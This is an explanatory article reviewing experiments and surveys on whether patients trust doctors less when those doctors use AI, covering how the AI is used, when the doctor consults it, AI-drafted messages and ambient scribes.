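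One worry is **overreliance**, meaning that the doctor will accept the software's mistakes. The University of Würzburg's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the 2025 advertisement study's researchers as saying that people may fear doctors "blindly trust the AI", but calls this speculation. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 2,607 answers in which members of the German public explained their views in their own words. Participants did worry that wrong output from the AI would bias the doctor. However, people's explanations of their own reactions are not always accurate, and the rating scales in these experiments did not measure overreliance.

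**Uniqueness neglect** is the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to one's own case. It has the most direct evidence of any cause on the list. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. People who saw themselves as more unique were more reluctant. A mediation analysis suggested that uniqueness neglect was the reason, and the effect disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or asked about care for somebody else.

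Those experiments mostly concerned AI in place of a doctor, but Schaffernak and colleagues measured the same worry about doctors who use AI. Agreement that the patient's uniqueness would be neglected averaged 2.93 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features in an image and 3.24 when it also suggested a diagnosis. So the worry can grow even when a doctor still makes the decision, though both averages are on the disagreeing side of the scale. Reis and colleagues suggested uniqueness neglect as a possible explanation for the results of the 2024 experiment on labelled advice, but did not measure it. It fits that experiment rather badly, since the participants were reading replies to other people's questions.

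Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* tested a related cause, difficulty of understanding, in preregistered experiments. People feel that an algorithm is a "black box", and they overestimate how well they understand a human doctor's decisions. Both make them reluctant to use medical AI. Again, the researchers measured the cause properly, but for AI as the provider of care, so the experiments don't show whether patients find a doctor who uses AI harder to understand.

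The 2025 advertisement study lists **less human contact** as a possible reason for the penalty but has no data on it. Surveys show that patients do have this concern. In *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Khullar, Casalino and colleagues, 2022), 69.6% of 926 Americans surveyed in December 2019 were somewhat or very concerned that AI would mean less time with clinicians. In *Expectations and concerns of primary healthcare patients in rural areas*, a survey in Poland, losing direct contact with the doctor was the most common worry about AI, ahead of the lack of a case-by-case approach and the risk of errors. *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of interview studies, gives one reason why contact matters: some patients said that a doctor's body language helped them to feel supported and to trust the advice.

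None of this shows that people rate a doctor lower because they expect less contact. People could as easily expect administrative AI to increase contact, because a doctor who spends less time typing has more time to look at the patient. The participants who saw the advertisement mentioning administrative AI either did not think of this or did not believe it.

Concerns about privacy and cost are also possible explanations for the penalty. Khullar and colleagues found that 70.8% of respondents were concerned about the confidentiality of their health information and 68.4% about higher costs. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients in 15 focus groups raised concerns about data security, cost, safety and the loss of choice. Unlike most of the other explanations, privacy could account for the penalty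 for using AI for paperwork, because software that writes notes or bills has to handle medical records. It less easily explains why patients would see the doctor as less empathetic, unless disliking one thing about a doctor lowers their opinion of the doctor's other qualities.

Having a concern is also different from acting on it. Respondents were given each worry and asked how much it concerned them, which makes it easy to agree. Among the same people, 55% expected AI to make American health care better within five years, and only 6% expected it to make care worse. If worry about AI led directly to distrust, one would expect more pessimism.

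The general view can be correct even if no single one of these causes explains the penalty. Different people may have different objections, and the average penalty would then persist across tasks because each kind of AI use bothers someone. This is a reasonable defence, but if the penalty is a sum of separate worries, a doctor who addresses the main ones should be able to reduce it.

### What the view has to explain

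After giving their ratings, participants in the second 2024 study could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. This was the study's only measure of behavior. In the "human" group, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% in the "AI" group and 22.9% in the "human + AI" group. Neither AI group differed significantly from the "human" group. Defenders of the general view can object that saving a link shows curiosity rather than trust, which Reis and colleagues concede, but a person who distrusts a source of medical advice has little reason to save a link to it. With 410 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about eight percentage points or more.

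People also seem quite willing to accept AI when they know that it performs better, which is a harder problem for this view. In three of the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, participants chose between a human provider and an alternative, either human or automated, for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or a pacemaker implant. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) re-examines the published averages. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the automated provider scored between 4.64 and 5.25 when it was slightly better than the human and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better. People preferred the better machine, although they would have preferred an equally superior human by a wider margin.

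Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and that people weigh this resistance against other things, such as accuracy. That seems right, and it suggests a more modest version of the general view, that mentioning AI may lower trust when people are told nothing else about it. The advertisements and the labelled replies didn't tell participants how well the AI worked, so participants had nothing to weigh against their dislike of it.

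Other experiments found no penalty. A 2008 follow-up to the work of Arkes and colleagues, with 190 participants, found no significant difference between a doctor with a decision aid and one without. Schaffernak and colleagues reviewed the newer vignette experiments and described the results as inconsistent, with some finding less trust in a doctor who uses AI and others finding about as much as in a doctor who works alone. The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from Longoni and colleagues, who did the most to establish resistance to medical AI. In the last of their nine studies from 2019, the resistance went away when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it, which suggests that mentioning AI is not enough by itself to lower trust.

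## The view that trust depends on how the doctor uses AI

One eye doctor has software mark suspicious spots on a scan, then works out what they mean. Another reads the software's diagnosis and confirms it. A patient might reasonably trust the first doctor more. If so, knowing that a doctor uses AI isn't enough to predict much. The penalty should depend on what the software does, when the doctor consults it and who makes the decision. When people hear only that a doctor uses AI, their ratings will depend on how they imagine the doctor using it.

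This would help explain why the vignette experiments disagree. Schaffernak and colleagues point out that earlier studies typically compared a single form of AI support with a doctor alone or a machine alone. Their own experiments, published in August 2026, varied the form of support.

### Two kinds of help with an eye scan

The 489 participants in the first experiment were mostly young Germans who worked while studying part-time. They imagined being the patient in four eye consultations: a check for diabetic eye damage, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of disease risk from images of the eye, and a follow-up for glaucoma. Eye doctors helped write the descriptions, each of which explained why the patient had come and how the doctor examined the eye and reached a diagnosis.

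Only the last part varied. In one version, the doctor analysed the retinal images unaided. In another, software highlighted features in the images (descriptive support). In the third, the software also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed (diagnostic support). The doctor made the final diagnosis in every version, so no participant was judging AI as a replacement for a doctor. Each participant read the same version in all four consultations and so couldn't compare it with the others. The doctor was always a stranger, which kept participants from thinking of their own doctor.

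| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Descriptive AI | Diagnostic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Diagnostic support scored significantly lower on trust and trustworthiness than descriptive support or no AI, which did not differ significantly from each other on any measure. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove them equal, but the published standard errors make it unlikely that descriptive support lowered trust by more than about 0.1 points. The pattern held across the four consultations, and there was no sign that people minded diagnostic support more in an emergency than at a routine check.

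Willingness to follow the advice hardly changed, and the differences in the last row could easily be chance (p = 0.21). This is surprising because the treatment plan showed one of the largest effects in the October 2026 study. One possible reason is that people in that study were reading advertisements and had no diagnosis to worry about. In the eye consultations, the doctor always found something that needed action, and Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that patients may accept treatment to be on the safe side even when they feel uneasy about how the doctor decided on it. Patients might be less willing to follow a doctor who used AI and then advised doing nothing. The measure was also weak because it was a single question and most answers were already near the top of the scale.

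### When the doctor looks first

In answers to open questions after the ratings, some participants proposed that the doctor should reach a diagnosis before seeing what the software suggests. Schaffernak and colleagues built their second experiment around this idea. They divided 570 people into five groups and varied the kind of support and its timing. The doctor looked at the software's output either together with the scan or only after assessing the scan alone.

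| What the doctor used | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive AI, together with the scan | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive AI, after the doctor's assessment | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic AI, together with the scan | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic AI, after the doctor's assessment | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

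When the doctor viewed everything together, trust was 0.64 points lower with diagnostic than with descriptive support. When the doctor judged the scan first, the gap was 0.19 points and no longer statistically significant. This difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be explained by chance (p = 0.007). Timing barely affected ratings for descriptive support, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because ratings for diagnostic support rose.

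People in the experiment also trusted decisions made with descriptive support more than decisions made with no AI, whichever order the doctor followed (p = 0.04 and 0.01). The researchers had not predicted this result, which counts against the view that mentioning AI always lowers trust. It needs to be replicated, though, because the same difference was only 0.09 points in the first experiment, and the doctor's trustworthiness did not rise significantly in either experiment.

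This time, people were slightly less willing to follow the advice when the doctor viewed a suggested diagnosis together with the scan than when the doctor used either form of descriptive support. But no kind of AI use in either experiment made people significantly less willing to follow the advice than they were with an unaided doctor.

In the second experiment, the doctor who read the scan first also told the patient the result before using the software, so participants knew the doctor had reached an independent judgement. One wrote that the AI was not unsettling, "but only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading the scan first from the effect of telling the patient the result. A doctor who reads the scan first but does not say so may gain no trust.

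Many people also missed the details, with 189 of the 850 respondents failing a question about what the software did or when the doctor consulted it. The researchers excluded them, along with others who rushed or failed attention checks. Including those who had failed the questions about the AI gave the same pattern. Still, if that many people miss how the doctor uses AI when they have it in writing, some patients will miss it in a consultation.

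Participants in both studies averaged 25 years of age, and about 70% were women. Most probably had little reason to worry about glaucoma. The studies are a good test of whether the kind of support can matter, but they are less useful for estimating how much it matters to the older patients typical of eye clinics.

### The fear that the doctor will lean on the software

The open answers help explain why timing might matter. Many participants liked the idea of software that catches what a tired doctor overlooks, but they worried about overreliance. One imagined a stressed doctor passing on the software's recommendation, even if it was wrong, to get through the day's work. Another feared that "people rely on AI very quickly". Several wanted to see the doctor question the results.

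Schaffernak and colleagues conclude that people distrust diagnostic support for two reasons. Participants expected software to be worse than a doctor at making a diagnosis, because a diagnosis depends on the whole patient and not just the picture. They also thought a wrong diagnosis from the software would mislead the doctor more directly than a wrongly highlighted spot. A doctor who has already reached a conclusion is harder to mislead, so looking before consulting the software should reduce the second concern even if the first remains.

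Young people interviewed for an earlier study, *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had a similar idea. They wanted the doctor to see the patient either before consulting the AI or before making any decision. A 15-year-old said the AI "should be more of a double checker".

The participants may well be right about this. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people who had to commit to an answer before seeing AI advice relied less on the advice when it was wrong. In the terms of the trustworthiness assessment model, a doctor who examines the case before consulting the AI gives patients a fairly good cue, because this habit, unlike the doctor's age or clothing, probably protects patients from some errors.

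However, clinics often buy such software to save time, and reading each scan twice reduces that saving. Doctors may also see a fixed order of work as a threat to their autonomy, or hesitate to tell a patient that the software's result differed from their own reading.

### Colleagues are harder to reassure

The clinicians surveyed by Yang and colleagues also minded AI less when the doctor used it to check a decision than when it was the main tool. Their ratings of the doctor's clinical skill fell 56% less when AI was only a check. Ratings of overall competence fell 54% less, and ratings of the quality of care, given on a scale of one to five stars, fell 46% less.

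The doctor in this experiment recommended the same new diabetes drug in every version. The skill score came from two questions, one of them about how appropriate that recommendation was, and answers to the two were closely correlated (0.86). So the clinicians probably thought less of the same recommendation when the doctor had used AI to make it.

Checking removed the penalty in Germany but only about half of it at Johns Hopkins, and differences between the studies may explain why. The tools differed, since software that reads retinal images does a narrower task than a chatbot that helps choose drugs. The clinicians read that the AI served as "an additional level of verification", whereas the German participants read that the doctor gave an opinion first. The clinicians were also judging a colleague's skill, not deciding whether to accept treatment. Yang and colleagues suggest that people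 see a request for help as a sign of weakness and credit a good decision to the tool. That could explain why some of the penalty remained, but they did not test it.

A result from the general public is harder to reconcile with this view. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, ran a survey experiment with four groups and found that people trusted doctors who explicitly avoided AI in diagnosis more than doctors who used it, whether moderately or extensively. If patients cared mainly about doctors relying too heavily on AI, one would expect them to accept moderate use.

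A defender of the view can reply that "moderate" describes how much AI a doctor uses, but not what the AI does or who makes the decisions. Some people also find a doctor's promise to avoid AI attractive in itself, as in the October 2026 study. Both points are fair, but the result suggests that doctors gain little by assuring patients that they use AI only in moderation.

### Choosing between two visits

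Schaffernak and colleagues varied two features of AI support. Researchers often use a conjoint experiment to compare many features at once. In these experiments, people choose between packages of features that vary at random. For example, a person's choice between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby gives some indication of how much they value a short commute. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

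*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a preregistered survey of 3,000 American adults from December 2024 to January 2025. Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In this scenario, a booth at a medical facility photographed the rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. Participants then saw six pairs of possible visits, all at the same price. For each pair, they chose one visit and rated their trust in both diagnoses from 1 to 5.

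The choices involved trade-offs. In one example, the first visit had a clinician present and an AI that outperformed specialists, but the AI was trained on data from mostly white, male and wealthy people and lacked approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator. The second visit had no clinician, and its AI had FDA approval but was only about as good as a general practitioner.

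For each detail, the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect. This is how much changing that detail alone changes the chance that someone chooses a visit, averaged over all combinations of the other details.

| Detail of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
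| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certification | +11.1 |
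| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Because people had to pick one visit from each pair, they chose the average visit half the time. An effect of 18.4 points therefore means they chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and about 41% of those without. Trust ratings followed much the same order. According to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*, an AI better than a specialist raised trust by 0.68 points on the five-point scale.

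Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. That is true across the wide range they tested, from an AI worse than a general practitioner to one better than a specialist, but few clinics would knowingly buy the worst of these. Once the AI is as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, which is less than a clinician's presence adds. So the results are also consistent with patients wanting reasonably good software and caring a great deal about the doctor.

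Oddly, people rated an AI trained on data skewed towards white, wealthy men no lower than an AI whose training data they knew nothing about. They may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or perhaps many did not see why skewed data would matter for a rash.

The method has the advantage of capturing what patients choose, not just what they call important in the abstract, as Bracic explains in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. But the choices were hypothetical and, more importantly here, every visit involved AI. The survey shows that people distinguish sharply between ways of using AI, but it cannot show whether any of them would be as popular as a visit without AI. It would not detect a fixed dislike of AI that applied equally to every visit.

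### When the software agrees or disagrees

A patient may also learn what the software concluded. In the experiment with the chatbot "Dr. Alex", the AI assistant either agreed or disagreed with the doctor's recommendation of cognitive behavioural therapy. The German texts left out the software's conclusion.

The journal article *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier conference paper, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), both report in their abstracts that the doctor seemed lazier when the AI agreed with the doctor. Penn State's news release links this impression to disagreement instead, but the researchers' own abstracts are the better authority. According to the abstracts, agreement also made the doctor's recommendation more credible, while disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain,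 which lowered trust.

This makes the outsourcing explanation more plausible than the news release suggests. If a doctor seems lazy even when the software confirms the advice, the impression cannot come only from the software catching a mistake. Perhaps people wonder what the doctor contributed when a machine reached the same answer. But the experiment compared cases where the AI agreed with the doctor to cases where it disagreed, so it cannot show how much trust the doctor lost or gained by consulting the AI at all.

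The experiment was also small, with 135 participants, and its doctor was a chatbot. The effects appeared only among the slightly more than half who found the chatbot humanlike. Results from a text conversation with software may not apply to in-person visits with a human doctor.

Advertising a doctor's agreement with AI does not seem to help much either. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 participants looked at a doctor's profile that reported 90% agreement with either AI systems or human experts. Overall, neither figure significantly changed the doctor's credibility or people's intention to visit. Among participants with low or moderate faith in the accuracy and objectivity of machines, the AI figure lowered both, so the claim may put off the people it was meant to reassure.

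AI may affect trust differently when patients consult it themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that people whose own AI assessment matched their doctor's tended to trust the doctor more. When the two differed, they rarely sided with the AI and mostly asked for clarification or saw another doctor. The link between agreement and trust is a correlation, and people who already trust their doctor may be more likely to see agreement. But it fits the idea that patients value a second opinion most when they know it is independent of the first.

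### Why paperwork is the hard case

The 2025 advertisement study is hard to reconcile with this view, because even administrative AI lowered people's ratings of a doctor. If patients lose trust because they fear that AI will sway the diagnosis, software that handles bills and letters should not bother them. Descriptive support for reading a scan is much closer to the diagnosis, yet in Germany it did not lower trust in the doctor.

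The two studies differ in ways that might account for this. The advertisements only named a purpose for the AI, while the eye-clinic texts described an examination in which the doctor clearly did the work. People may also react to the advertising itself and wonder why a doctor would promote their use of office software. The participants in one study were American adults of all ages, and those in the other were young German students. An experiment could test the first explanation by describing a consultation in which the doctor uses paperwork software and checks the notes before signing them. If the penalty disappeared, the cause would be mentioning AI without describing how the doctor uses it.

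Until someone runs that experiment, the strict version of the view, in which only the software's part in the decision matters, looks wrong. A looser version still holds, in which merely mentioning AI tends to reduce trust in the doctor somewhat and explaining more fully how the doctor works can prevent the loss. A fuller explanation doesn't always help, though. The German participants who learned that the doctor viewed a suggested diagnosis alongside the scan trusted the decision less because of that detail.

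### One scan described in three ways

Suppose a clinic has software that reads photographs of the retina, marks possible damage and suggests a diagnosis. A man with diabetes comes for his yearly check and has early damage in one eye. The doctor could tell him about the software in at least three ways.

The shortest is "We use AI to help read your scans." This is true, but he has to guess whether the software or the doctor makes the diagnosis. It resembles the one-line advertisements that lowered trust in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, although he would hear it from a doctor who could answer questions. It also leaves out most of what seems to make patients comfortable. *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026), epocrates' summary of recent research, lists a clear benefit, an explanation of the AI's role and a clinician who remains responsible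 for the final decision.

A second version is "The AI found early diabetic damage. I looked at its result together with your scan, and I agree." The patient now knows much more, including that the doctor may have followed the software. This corresponds to the arrangement that ranked last for trust in both German experiments, with scores of 5.00 and 4.87 out of 7. The doctor's "I agree" may not help much. In the Dr. Alex experiment, agreement made the advice seem more credible but the doctor seem lazier, even though the doctor had spoken first.

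In the third version the doctor begins with the eye. "I've looked at your scan, and I can see early diabetic damage here. Now I'll run some software that reads these scans, in case I've missed anything. Then you and I will decide what to do." The evidence for its parts varies in strength:

- **The doctor's own finding comes first.** This has the best support. In the second German experiment, trust with diagnostic support was 5.35 when the doctor gave an opinion first and 4.87 when the doctor viewed everything together. Among the clinicians at Johns Hopkins, using AI as a check removed only about half of the penalty.
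- **The software is there to catch mistakes.** Many German participants asked for this in their own words, but no experiment isolated the phrase. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment about an AI device, found that information about what the device added made no significant difference to trust or to people's intention to use it.
- **The doctor stays in charge.** In the same experiment, information about a clinician's oversight raised the odds that people would intend to use the device by a factor of 1.47. That would turn a 50% chance into about 60%. It also made people less likely to want a second opinion. In the conjoint survey, a clinician's presence added 18.4 points.

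The doctor could also say that the regulator has approved the software and that it performs about as well as a specialist. In the device experiment, information about approval multiplied the odds of intending to use the device by 1.73, and high rather than low performance multiplied the odds of trusting its results by 1.48. The conjoint survey found effects in the same direction. W. Nicholson Price, one of the survey's researchers, says in Wighton's article that clinicians should know whether their software is approved and how well it performs, and be ready to tell patients.

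Adding all these gains together would be a mistake, because the conjoint survey estimated the average effect of each detail and did not test particular combinations. A patient who has just heard that the doctor reads every scan, for example, may not care about the regulator. A long explanation of the software could also make a minor part of the visit seem major.

The third version also has to be true. A doctor who always opens the scan with the software's marks already on it cannot honestly claim to have looked first. To make that claim, the doctor would have to read the scan before seeing the marks, which takes more time.

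The software will sometimes disagree with the doctor. For those cases, Cheng Chen, who led the Dr. Alex experiment, suggests in Penn State's release that the doctor mention that one of the tools has highlighted a few points and offer to explore them with the patient. Her colleague S. Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the software might differ, for instance because it was trained on data from people unlike the patient. Both suggestions sound sensible, but the experiment did not compare ways of telling patients about a disagreement.

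None of these studies tested such wording in a clinic. Aarhus University's *Patients say “Yes..ish” to the use of AI in dentistry* says its team is developing tools to help dental clinics explain AI to patients, and Schaffernak and colleagues call for studies in real clinical settings that measure what patients do. An eye clinic could run one fairly cheaply. Doctors who do read the scan first would, at random, either tell patients so or mention only the AI, and the clinic would count how many patients come back for treatment.

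## The view that experiments with invented doctors say little about real care

On this view, the AI-use penalty is real in experiments but a poor guide to what happens when people see their own doctor. Participants in the October 2026 study knew only a doctor's face, name and position on AI. Someone who has had the same doctor for ten years knows how that doctor handled a bad back, a sick child and a lost test result, so learning that the doctor uses AI may have little effect on their trust.

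An invented example shows why a line about AI could matter less to patients who already know their doctor. Suppose people judge a doctor by averaging everything they know, with each item scored from 1 to 7. For someone who has seen only a pleasant portrait, which scores 5, adding a line about AI that scores 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. A long-standing patient also remembers eight good visits, each scoring 5, so the same line lowers the average from 5 to 4.8.

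In real judgements, a single fact can outweigh many others. Eight good visits would not reassure a patient who learned that the surgeon drinks before operating. The view therefore also requires that people who know their doctor treat AI use as a minor fact. Reis and colleagues partly support this by conceding that AI stood out more in their advertisements than it would in practice.

### A hospital's own patients

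Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, tested people with experience of hospital care. In April 2019 they invited all 860 members of the patient panel at a university hospital in Utrecht, the Netherlands, and 398 took part. Each person read one of two cases. In the high-risk case, they imagined being the parent of a premature baby who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the low-risk case, they imagined having rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended a treatment either alone or with support from AI software.

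Participants then rated the doctor's competence, integrity (being honest and careful with private information) and benevolence (caring about the patient's interests):

| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | With AI | Chance that a person in the no-AI group gave the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk: competence | 5.8 | 5.6 | 56% |
| High risk: integrity | 6.3 | 6.0 | 58% |
| High risk: benevolence | 5.8 | 5.8 | 53% |
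| Low risk: competence | 6.0 | 6.0 | 53% |
| Low risk: integrity | 6.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Low risk: benevolence | 6.0 | 6.0 | 49% |

The last column comes from the researchers' Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other. For integrity in the high-risk case, there were 93 × 92 = 8,556 such pairs. Counting ties as half, the person in the AI group gave the higher rating in 3,590 pairs (42%), and the person in the no-AI group did so in the other 58%.

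None of the six differences is statistically significant, and the closest is integrity in the high-risk case (p = 0.06). But 58% is also the figure Reis and colleagues found in 2024 for the reliability of advice labelled "human + AI", with several times as many participants. With about 92 people in each high-risk group, the Utrecht study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a penalty of the size found online, so supporters of this view can't safely conclude that real patients don't mind. The low-risk results are more reassuring, since the two groups gave almost identical ratings.

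In the high-risk case, women rated the AI-using doctor significantly lower on competence (a median of 5.4 against 6.0) and integrity (5.8 against 6.5), while men did not. This needs replication because only 40 women read the high-risk case with AI, and the researchers checked five participant characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

The participants were real patients, but the doctor was still invented, so the study can show whether experience of illness changes how people react to AI. It cannot show whether knowing the doctor changes their reaction.

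### What patients say about doctors they know

In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Minteer and colleagues asked people about their own doctors. They ran three online focus groups in October and November 2022 with 42 American patients, who typed their answers over two days. The groups discussed four uses of AI in heart care, such as a stethoscope that classifies heart murmurs.

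Participants generally said their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI. One said this opinion rested on personal contact and "the trust that has been built up over the years". Some would think more highly of the doctor for keeping up with technology. Most would not think less of a doctor who disagreed with the AI, though some would want a second opinion.

This is the view's central claim in patients' own words, but the evidence is weak. The participants came from a registry of research volunteers, and 34 of the 42 had at least a bachelor's degree. They were also predicting how they would react, and could read one another's answers as they did.

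*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) draws on interviews in 2024 with 18 Norwegian men. AI had helped to diagnose their prostate cancer, so they could describe their own experience instead of predicting how they would react. They said they trusted the AI because they trusted the staff who used it, and one explained that "it really comes down to trust in the person."

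In the advertisement experiments, people's doubts about AI seem to have made them trust the doctor less, whereas in Norway, people's confidence in the doctor made them trust the AI more. Perhaps people use whichever they know better to judge the other, which would explain both results.

But the men's trust had conditions. They wanted a doctor to make the final decision and answer for any mistake. One said trust in the health system would suffer if a doctor dismissed the AI's warning and the cancer then grew. So even patients who trust their doctor care how the doctor uses AI. All 18 men had low-risk cancer and had agreed to the AI, and men who refused the AI might have described their doctors differently.

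### Messages that AI helped to write

AI-drafted messages are a useful test because patients can judge the message itself as well as the label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke, a health system in North Carolina. Nearly all the committee's members were current or former patients, and 1,455 of 2,511 responded.

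Over three weeks in late 2023, participants read replies to three invented messages: a request for a refill, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Either doctors or ChatGPT had written each reply. Regardless of the real author, the researchers chose at random whether to tell participants that a human had written the reply, that AI had written it, or nothing about the author. Because some of the labels were false, the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the text.

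On a 5-point scale, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, and 0.09 points lower than with no label. Yet participants rated replies written by AI higher than those written by humans, by 0.30 points for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. The effects of label and authorship did not interact significantly, so they can be added. A reply written by AI and labelled as such would score about 0.17 points higher on satisfaction than one written by a human and labelled as human.

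Here people had a text to judge, and its quality mattered more than the label. But there was still a penalty. Overall, 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as AI, compared with 82% for replies labelled as human. The penalty was no smaller for a routine refill than for a possible cancer.

This was still an experiment with invented messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated messages or real ones with identifying details removed. In live pilots, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. To test disclosure in real correspondence, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group of patients about the AI and follow what they did next.

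### Do patients refuse AI scribes?

There is much more evidence from real visits about ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Scribes are a form of administrative AI, which lowered ratings of doctors in the 2025 advertisement study. If that penalty carries over to practice, we would expect many patients to refuse a scribe or rate their visits lower.

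Few patients seem to refuse AI scribes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Of the 89 who routinely asked for consent, 79 said that no more than 10% of patients declined. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, reports that its doctors in Northern California used a scribe more than 2.5 million times in a year, and that most of the patients surveyed were pleased with it. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a pilot in palliative care, patients agreed to a scribe in all 21 cases.

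These rates probably understate how many patients object. More than a third of the British scribe users did not routinely ask. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, interviewed 18 clinicians in New York and found that some relied on a "gut feeling" to pick out patients who would not like the scribe. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that doctors sometimes avoided introducing the scribe. Patients may also find it awkward to say no to a doctor face to face.

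Consent also depends on what patients are told. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients who had experience with scribes, and 77 of them were comfortable with their doctor using one. After a brief description, 81.6% agreed to the scribe's use, but only 55.3% agreed after reading about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. The drop casts doubt on the idea that AI hardly matters to people who know their doctor, although the fuller description raised worries about companies and data as well as about AI.

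*Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of patients who had just had a visit with a scribe. At Stanford, doctors had to tell patients about the recording, and patients could decline. Of 2,202 respondents, 73.6% wanted the doctor to use the scribe again, 18.9% did not, and the rest gave no answer. Most respondents were 70 or older. The survey left out anyone who had declined and did not ask about trust, and its response rate is unknown. Even so, nearly one in five respondents had accepted the scribe but did not want it again, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that all patients are happy with the scribe.

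### Patients' ratings before and after

Four studies compare how patients rated real visits with and without a scribe.

van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch family doctors, 264 before the scribe arrived and 271 after. Davis, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care*, compared scores for 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York, before and after they began using one. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, did the same in Hawaii, where 45 of the 79 clinicians used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes.

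The fourth study compares visits from the same period. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 8,900 patient surveys from 14 American emergency departments, where clinicians chose whether to use the AI scribe for each note.

| Study | Did patients know about the scribe? | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
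| van Linschoten and colleagues | They consented to the study, but most did not notice the scribe | Relationship with staff, from 1 to 5: up 0.03 (not significant) |
| Davis and colleagues | Yes, clinicians asked for consent | Concern for the patient's worries, out of 100: 94.3 before, 96.2 after. Likelihood of recommending the clinician: 94.0 before, 94.9 after (not significant) |
| Harvey and colleagues | Yes, clinicians asked for verbal consent | Clinician definitely listened carefully: 92.6% before, 93.2% after (not significant) |
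| Kashiouris and colleagues | The comparison does not separate patients who knew from those who did not | Top rating for listening: 76.6% without, 82.0% with. Top rating for likelihood of recommending: 75.0% without, 77.6% with (not significant) |

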